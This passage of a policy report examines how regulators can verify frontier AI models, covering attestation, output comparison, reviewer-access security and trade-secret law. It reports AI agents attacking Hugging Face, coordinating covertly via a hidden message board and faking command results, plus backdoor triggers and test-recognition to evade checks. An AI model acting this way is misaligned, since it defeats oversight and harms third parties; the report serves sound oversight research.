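Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this exposure. The developer produces a mathematical certificate that it ran a particular computation on data with a particular hash, and the reviewer can check the certificate without seeing the data. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the certificate, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They point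 out that rules based on training compute currently depend on developers' own reports.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | What the reviewer needs or has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs | The data, code and checkpoints |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A program on the developer's machines |
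| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Training costs about 5 times as much | Public data and checkpoints, and enough people to check every step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the step itself | The cryptography, and hashes of the right files |

None of these methods has been shown to work on frontier models. Training OPEN-1B took less than 1/2,000 of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer also has to prepare before training begins, so a regulator cannot use these methods to check the history of an existing model. To get such evidence about the next generation of models, a regulator would have to ask for it before developers start training them.

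### Matching the reviewed weights to the deployed ones

Hashes make it easy to compare two files of weights. The reviewer puts the hash of the reviewed weights in the report. If the model is open-weight, anyone can hash the published file and see whether the two hashes match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign their statements about training and attach them to the hash of the exact file, so that nobody can reuse the statements for a different model. A signed statement can still be false, because the signature only shows who made it.

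Customers of a closed model never see the weights file, so the developer could send the reviewer the correct hash while running other weights on its servers. To prevent this, the developer can use hardware attestation, which means running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose processor signs a report of the software running inside it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version for secret weights. The server software is public, so a reviewer can read it and confirm that it computes the hash of whatever weights it loads. The processor's signed report then shows that this software was running and which hash it computed.

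A similarly named proposal, *Attestable Audits* (2025), also covers the review itself. The protected environment runs the safety test and publishes a signed record linking the model's hash to its score. When customers use the model later, the environment compares the hash of the loaded weights with the one in the record and does not run the model if they differ.

Cloud companies already sell the basic technology, and *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that developers could comply within two or three years if a rule required it. But Google and Amazon do not offer it through their main services for running AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such feature. Xia and colleagues point out that users have to trust the company that made the processor.

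A matching hash of the weights does not prove that the product behaves as it did in the review. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) explains that a developer can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by modifying its activations as it runs, the way it chooses among likely tokens, or its filters. The paper proposes separate hashes for these parts and a signed log of every change to them.

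### Comparing outputs

Without hardware attestation, a reviewer can repeatedly send the same prompts to the product and the reviewed model, then test whether their answers differ more than chance would explain. A reviewer with the weights has an advantage over ordinary customers because the reviewer knows exactly which model produced the reference answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways a provider could make it difficult to check which model it is serving. It could serve a compressed version of the same model, which gives very similar answers. It could send only some requests to a different model, or recognise a well-known test and use the genuine model only for that test. Reviewers can counter this last method by using ordinary customer accounts and unpublished prompts. This is easier than spotting manipulated responses when the developer controls every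 answer the reviewer sees.

If a provider sends 5% of requests to another model, a reviewer who makes 60 requests has a 95% chance of reaching that other model at least once. But one unusual answer proves little, so the reviewer needs many more requests to establish a pattern. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from 10 families and includes a method for estimating the share of requests sent to a substitute.

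Comparing the disclosed model's outputs with the deployed model's is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If Heron's developer gave the regulator a clean version and deployed the one with the planted trigger, both would give the same answers until somebody typed the trigger phrase.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more intrusive check for cases where the two sides barely trust each other. Devices attached to the data centre's network would record what the computers send and receive, and an isolated system would re-run the computations behind a random sample of that traffic to check that only approved models had produced it.

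### Models that change often

These methods are easiest to use on a model that stays the same, but developers keep changing theirs. If Heron's developer released a new version every week, the model under review would be about four versions out of date by the end of a 20-business-day review.

A hash changes just as much after a tiny adjustment as after a complete retraining, so it shows the reviewer that the weights are different but not whether the difference matters. The reviewer can compare the outputs of the two versions to get some idea of how much ordinary behaviour has changed. Repeating the most important safety tests is better, particularly after fine-tuning, which can restore a suppressed ability in a few steps.

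The developer could also prove how it updated the model between versions. A small update might use a few million tokens, while the original training used trillions, so re-running the whole update would take relatively little compute. The reviewer could start with the weights from the last review, repeat the update on the declared data, and check that the result matches the new weights. The reviewer would not have to verify the original training again, and could reserve full reviews for updates that are large or use reinforcement learning, which is much harder to repeat.

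## The security risk of giving reviewers access, and ways to reduce it

Reviewer access, which here means a reviewer's permission to work with a model, is a security risk because it increases the number of people who can obtain the weights or use a version of the model that the public cannot. The strictest checks on a developer's honesty need the most access. For example, to verify a training run with the procedure that Choi and colleagues propose, a reviewer needs the data, the code and every saved copy of the weights, which are the same files a thief would want.

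### What each form of access adds

Giving the reviewer a copy of the weights adds the most risk, because a thief can then attack whichever of the two sites has the weaker defences. Hosted and on-site access create no second copy, but they add accounts, laptops and people that an attacker can target, and anyone who steals a reviewer's password gets the same access as the reviewer.

More limited access can still leak information through the model's outputs. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see each token's probability can work out details of the model's size and architecture. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model and tests its filters also learns which harmful requests get through, and a record of those requests would help an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

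Ordinary API access carries some of these risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. Any paying customer can attempt this with a released model, so giving a reviewer the same access adds little risk. A reviewer adds more risk when given an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

Reports on training data also need protection. If a reviewer listed the Portuguese virology papers in Heron's data by title, someone planning an attack could use the list to decide what to read.

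### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Suppose Heron has one trillion parameters and its developer stores each in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy them over a network is:

time in seconds = size in bits / speed in bits per second

At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in about 2.2 hours, and could finish before the security team arrived in the morning. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days. The hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND describes work by slowing theft in this way. Data can still enter quickly, so a reviewer can still send in thousands of test questions.

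The table shows how a limit of one megabit per second would affect different kinds of review. It assumes 3,000 test conversations of 500 tokens each, and a model with 100 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte numbers per token.

| What leaves the machines | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the conversations | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| One layer's activations, averaged over each conversation | 48 megabytes | 6 minutes |
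| One layer's activations for every token | 24 gigabytes | 2.2 days |
| Every layer's activations for every token | 2.4 terabytes | 222 days |
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

A limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights hardly affects a reviewer who needs only text, or one layer of activations for a lie detector. A reviewer who wants activations from every layer would need to move more data than a thief copying the weights. That reviewer can run the analysis on those machines and send out only the results.

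A thief could get around a speed limit by compressing the weights. At two bits each, they would take up 250 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and could be transferred out in 23 days, less than the four calendar weeks of a 20-business-day review. A cap on the total amount of outgoing data would prevent this, and 50 gigabytes would be enough for most of the work in the table. Neither limit would stop someone from carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. They would also do little against distillation, because a million answers of 500 tokens each could be sent out in less than five hours. The developer would have to monitor the number and type of questions to detect distillation.

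### Break-ins through contractors and evaluators

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private online forum were using the model on the day it was announced. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used this person's credentials. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and AI training company. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

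Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had detected no breach of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

As far as the reports show, the group could use the model but did not obtain its weights. Without them, it could not have fine-tuned away the refusal training or posted copies online, and Anthropic could end its access. But Anthropic's worry was that Mythos could help hackers, who would only need to send it prompts. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when the story appeared.

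David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A review team of ten adds little risk by that reasoning, but how well each account is protected matters more than the number of people if Bloomberg is right that the leak began with someone who worked for an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's role requires, and logs of everything a reviewer does.

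Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has described two attacks on its systems. In March, a researcher mistakenly left a web application open to the internet. An attacker used it to steal a key to publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its normal evaluations also use enormous amounts of computing. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords.

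METR keeps its most sensitive material behind internal barriers, and the researcher whose key the attacker stole had no access to any of it. The barriers worked less well in May, when a database that METR had accidentally exposed was found to include some output from sensitive models, although it was supposed to contain nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public servers from its internal ones. An organisation that also held the weights of a frontier model would attract more capable attackers.

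### How well governments protect secrets

Governments have lost material at least as sensitive as a model's weights. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Such records would help a foreign intelligence service choose which officials to bribe or blackmail, possibly including those who review AI models.

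The federal centre that tests frontier models is part of the Commerce Department. The department was among the victims of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributed to Russian intelligence. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. These attacks affected ordinary office systems, where a sensible government would not keep model weights.

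Intelligence agencies have also had serious leaks. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the National Security Agency. The creators of WannaCry used one of these tools to spread it around the world. A CIA software engineer stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing it the next year. The CIA's internal inquiry estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that would include a one-terabyte set of model weights. The inquiry found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable disks, and that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the material.

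A government that runs a powerful model on its own computers also has to contain the model. Goyal and colleagues mention that autonomous OpenAI agents breached Australian government websites. A reviewer testing a model's hacking skills should therefore assume the model may attack the test network.

The main reply to these concerns is that some agencies protect secrets better than AI companies do. Agencies with classified networks can screen staff, guard buildings and detect foreign spies in ways that a company cannot. RAND concluded that developers would probably need such agencies' help to reach its highest security level. Companies have also had security lapses. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that outside researchers used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems and reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said the researchers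 did not reach the weights and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before they reported it.

Even if the reply is true, a second copy adds risk unless the first becomes safer. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the agency has a 1% chance, and the two are independent. Giving the agency a copy raises the chance that at least one of them loses the weights from 5% to nearly 6%. If the agency also helped the company reduce its own risk to 3%, the combined risk would be about 4%. If it gave the same help without taking a copy, the risk would be 3%. The agency's better security is therefore a good reason to trust it with a copy when a review needs one, but doesn't by itself justify making a copy.

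### What a reviewer can learn under each arrangement

Developers and reviewers can choose among several arrangements, which protect different things.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can learn | What limits the reviewer | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred copy | The results of any test on the weights, without the developer watching | The reviewer's own computers and skills, and no view of the product's filters | A second site for thieves to attack |
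| On-site work | The results of deep tests, plus documents and answers from staff | Short visits, and whatever the developer agrees to show | Visitors who could copy or remember secrets |
| Hosted white-box interface | The results of fine-tuning and tests on activations and gradients | The operations that the interface offers | Stolen accounts and detailed outputs |
| Secure enclave | The results of tests that both sides approved, with secret questions | Little room to explore, and slow computation on large models | Flaws in the processor or the approved program |
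| Embedded evaluators | How training, internal use and safety decisions work over months | The contract, and dependence on the company's goodwill | More insiders |

Reviewers may also have secrets to protect. A government that has written classified questions about weapons would not want to send them to a company's servers, where staff could read them or train the next model to answer them harmlessly. Giving the reviewer a copy of the model solves this problem but exposes the weights.

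A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can run a test without revealing the weights to the reviewer or the questions to the developer. The developer encrypts the weights, the reviewer encrypts the questions, and both inspect the program that will run the test. Each side releases its key only after the processor proves, through hardware attestation, that it is running this exact program. The program then decrypts the weights and questions inside the enclave, runs the test and sends out only the results that both sides agreed to, such as a score.

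The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in an early test of this idea with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but it was only a proof of concept. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves still required everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools would probably have to become more efficient before people could use them reliably on large models. An enclave also suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation, because a reviewer who wants to examine the activations behind a strange answer would need the developer to approve a new program.

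On-site work is less technically demanding. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, such as supervised document rooms, escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures take employees' time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people who know how to run them.

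Better arrangements could eventually give the public much stronger assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for pilots.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators do not need their own copy of the weights, and they can follow a model through training instead of testing it briefly before release.

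The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but its business ties to Anthropic give it a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

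Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the pledge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report from October, the researchers received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for deletions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the deletion.

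CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A company has to stop employees from sharing secrets with whomever they choose, but embedded evaluators will learn little if employees are afraid to talk to them. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help with both problems.

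On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It offers them saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity.

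thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators do not get employee-level access. The published terms support this. They grant access according to each assessment's needs, which is good security practice but lets OpenAI influence what an evaluator sees. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

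By late November, Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a narrower pilot. Both arrangements are voluntary, and none of the evaluators is a government body. Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But those inspectors answer to the regulator, and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

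Deeper access seems to produce firmer conclusions. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, that the depth of its access in one project let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what reviewers can learn under much tighter limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They took no payment from OpenAI.

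OpenAI gave the reviewers two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. The reviewers could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

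Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviews with nine researchers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but one of them set up a message board inside a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The investigators also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked. A reviewer who had the weights but not the transcripts could not have established any of this.

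The return visits made the report much stronger by allowing work that could not have been done in two days. At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, they received 1,196 from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

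The investigators could not send any prompts to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not change the model's instructions and see whether it would attack again. A supervised test on a computer with no network connection might have answered that question at little risk.

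Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI for most of the reading, because they had little time and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. Its summaries contained mistakes and often took the point of view of the agents they described, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The same problems could arise if AI summarised material too sensitive for auditors to see, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Wijk and colleagues could check some of the summaries against the original transcripts, but auditors would not have access to the originals.

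OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the agreed description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

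Security could justify some of these limits, such as locking up the main model and removing some technical details. It hardly explains the restriction to seven questions, since the investigators were already in the building and reading the agents' unedited reasoning, and a narrow list of questions does nothing to prevent theft. When a developer cites security, a regulator should ask which specific loss each restriction prevents.

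### Keeping new models from the British institute

Governments also restrict access for national security reasons. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

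Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before its release on 1 September, saying that only American organisations had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. The official described the request as standard policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so either American testers had finished with it first or the government applied the policy inconsistently. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

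Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by early May the White House had already opposed a plan by Anthropic to let more organisations use Mythos.

The official's argument has some force for a model that is good at hacking. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional user before those flaws are fixed is another possible source of a leak, and the Mythos reports suggest that leaks can happen on the first day. But the institute is a small, specialised body in an allied country, and it could prompt the model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the weights. Commercial interests may also play a part. British officials told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

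Testing a model in one country after another also takes time. A 30-day American review followed by a British one of 20 business days would take about eight weeks. American officials have told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so the British institute might not start until after the public release. The much smaller American centre would then have to find any serious problem before launch without British help.

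The two governments could test at the same time, with British staff working at the American test site or through a hosted interface that the developer can switch off. This would remove most of the delay without creating another copy of the weights. It would not satisfy officials who want to repair American systems before any foreign government sees the model, but they could limit that head start to a fixed number of days.

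## Trade secrets and the commercial cost of disclosure

A review could cost Heron's developer money even if nobody stole the weights, because a rival that learned how the developer chose and filtered its training data could copy the best ideas. Developers who resist disclosure argue that such information is valuable because it is secret, that disclosure puts that secrecy at risk, and that the gain in safety does not justify the loss. The fullest public version of this argument comes from xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of the Grok models, which is suing California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries.

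### What a rival would gain

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives legal data as an example. Many developers would collect rulings from the courts' own websites, but some might also use less obvious sources such as Justia, a legal information site. Others might assemble a private collection of legal briefs. xAI expects that rivals would immediately go after any source they lacked. It adds that the size of its datasets would show them what they were missing, and that its cleaning methods would show which data it thinks most useful.

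| What the rival learns | What it could do with the information |
|---|---|
| Broad categories of data | Very little, since nearly every developer uses web text, code and synthetic data |
| Names of sources and suppliers | Collect or license the same material |
| Proportions of each kind of data | Skip many of its own experiments |
| Filtering rules and practice tasks | Copy methods that are hard to work out from the finished model |
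| The weights | Run, fine-tune or distil the model itself |

Suppose Heron's developer trained 200 small models, at $50,000 each, to find the best mixture of web text, code and journals. A rival that saw the final percentages could save much of that $10 million and several months of work. The rival would still need the data, the computing power and the staff, and the best mixture for Heron might not suit its own model.

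Broad descriptions of training data are hard to defend as trade secrets. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a developer that has invented a better rule for filtering data. The developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under AB 2013 without apparent difficulty.

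CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) makes a weaker objection, that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. But xAI's claim is about which material it chose and how it combined it, and a California federal court held in 2006 that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

### How a regulator's files can become public

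When a developer shares a trade secret with a regulator in confidence, the commercial risk depends on how well the regulator protects it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and the government has assured the company that it will stay private. A developer that gave federal testers a list of its data suppliers on those terms could probably keep the list from a journalist who requested it.

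Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, which would cover an outside expert, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. By reference to the EU's trade secrets directive, the article makes an exception for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential.

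None of this prevents hacking, and the files can also get out through a lawsuit. Someone who sues a developer can ask the court to make the developer hand over the documents it gave a regulator. Judges usually limit who may see such material. xAI cites a 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, as evidence that courts recognise the value of training data. Such orders also support the case for disclosure, because they show that an opponent's lawyers and experts can work with secret material under rules that keep it from competitors.

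Officials and advisers also change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, discloses that after working on it, one writer joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Nothing suggests that any of them took company secrets with them, but a regulator that recruits from the same small group of experts will eventually employ people who later work for a competitor of a company it reviews. The regulator can require them to sign confidentiality agreements that outlast the job, and keep them off the files of companies they may soon join.

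AI companies already hire engineers from their rivals. xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its engineers to get xAI's trade secrets. A judge dismissed the case, and xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). Even if the accusation is false, a departing engineer who built a company's data filter is a greater leak risk than an official who once read a description of it.

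### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Legislators can also change the rules after a company has given a regulator its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court decided when such a change entitles the company to compensation.

Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell a product. In 1978, Congress let the agency publish much of the safety data and use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application. Monsanto sued under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

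The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise confidentiality, so later disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
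- After September 1978, companies knew that the EPA might share or publish their data. They submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides, so there was no taking.

Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could only claim compensation, not stop the programme. It was also disputing what the agency did with the data afterwards, not its duty to submit the data with its own applications. The case gives little support to a developer that objects to a confidential request from a safety regulator. But it gives regulators a reason to set out their confidentiality rules before they ask for anything, because breaking a promise later could be expensive.

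The Court narrowed this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court described permission to sell a dangerous pesticide as a valuable government benefit, but refused to treat ordinary raisin sales the same way. An AI developer in the United States does not currently need a licence to sell a chatbot, so it could compare itself to the raisin farmers. A system such as the one in the Senate bill S. 2938, which would bar developers from deploying a powerful model unless they met its requirements, would look more like the pesticide law.

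### xAI's case against California

xAI filed its suit on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day, it published a short disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets. In January, it asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI makes three constitutional claims. Its takings claim relies heavily on *Monsanto*, quoting its statement that the right to exclude others is "central to the very definition" of a trade secret. xAI argues that AB 2013 destroys this right entirely, which would be a taking regardless of the law's purpose. If the court disagrees, xAI asks it to weigh the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI began building models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law covers models released since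 2022.

Hattingh knows of no company that has won a claim that a law was an outright taking of its trade secret. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, as it was for pesticide makers, though that argument is weaker for models released before the law existed. On what companies could reasonably expect, he points out that California already requires disclosure of the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that nobody could safely assume in 2023 that AI would stay unregulated.

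xAI has a better precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public. The court said that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. But a brand's ingredients are much closer to a recipe than the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires.

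The company argues that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to say things it would rather not say. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It also argues that the law is too vague for a developer to tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI established its right to sue because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. The judge also accepted that a dataset could qualify as a trade secret. But xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company in this position can ask to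 file such details under seal rather than reveal its secrets publicly.

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, which was not enough. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which product to use, so the state would have to pass an easier test. He rejected the idea that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but said that the evidence did not yet show whether the law demanded more than it needed to. The vagueness claim did not persuade him either. xAI said that "dataset" was unclear, but had used the word throughout its own complaint.

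xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replied that xAI had still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. In a brief supporting the law, the Knight First Amendment Institute asks for a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

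Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But one judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision by 28 November. The original case is on hold during the appeal, and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeals court is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement for now, so its ruling may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

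Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad free speech ruling could undermine disclosure rules across the country, perhaps even if xAI loses. Hattingh considers California's frontier model law SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act safer because they deal with catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets.

Confidential reports to a regulator would probably be even safer from legal challenge. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, which under recent precedent can face a stricter test than a duty to report to the government. xAI also complains that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and a regulator could remove that objection by providing one.

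### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements may also protect foreign developers. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, from the others' companies as a condition of selling their software. Regulators and courts may still require the code or algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom has a similar ban, with exceptions for courts and some regulators.

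These clauses predate government requests for weights. A regulator could argue that they do not cover weights, because weights come from training and are not written by programmers as source code is. A developer could reply that weights determine what a model does, just as written instructions do in older software. Training data is even less like source code. The exception would clearly cover an investigation of one model after an incident, but a rule that made every foreign developer submit its training code before release might not count as a "specific" examination. Governments negotiating new agreements could avoid the dispute over weights and training data by naming both in the exception.

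### When an accurate answer becomes evidence

xAI presents AB 2013 mainly as a gift to its competitors, but copyright lawyers will read the summaries too. Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits that accuse the companies behind Grok of pirating books for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles, has filed a brief in support of California's law, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* describes.

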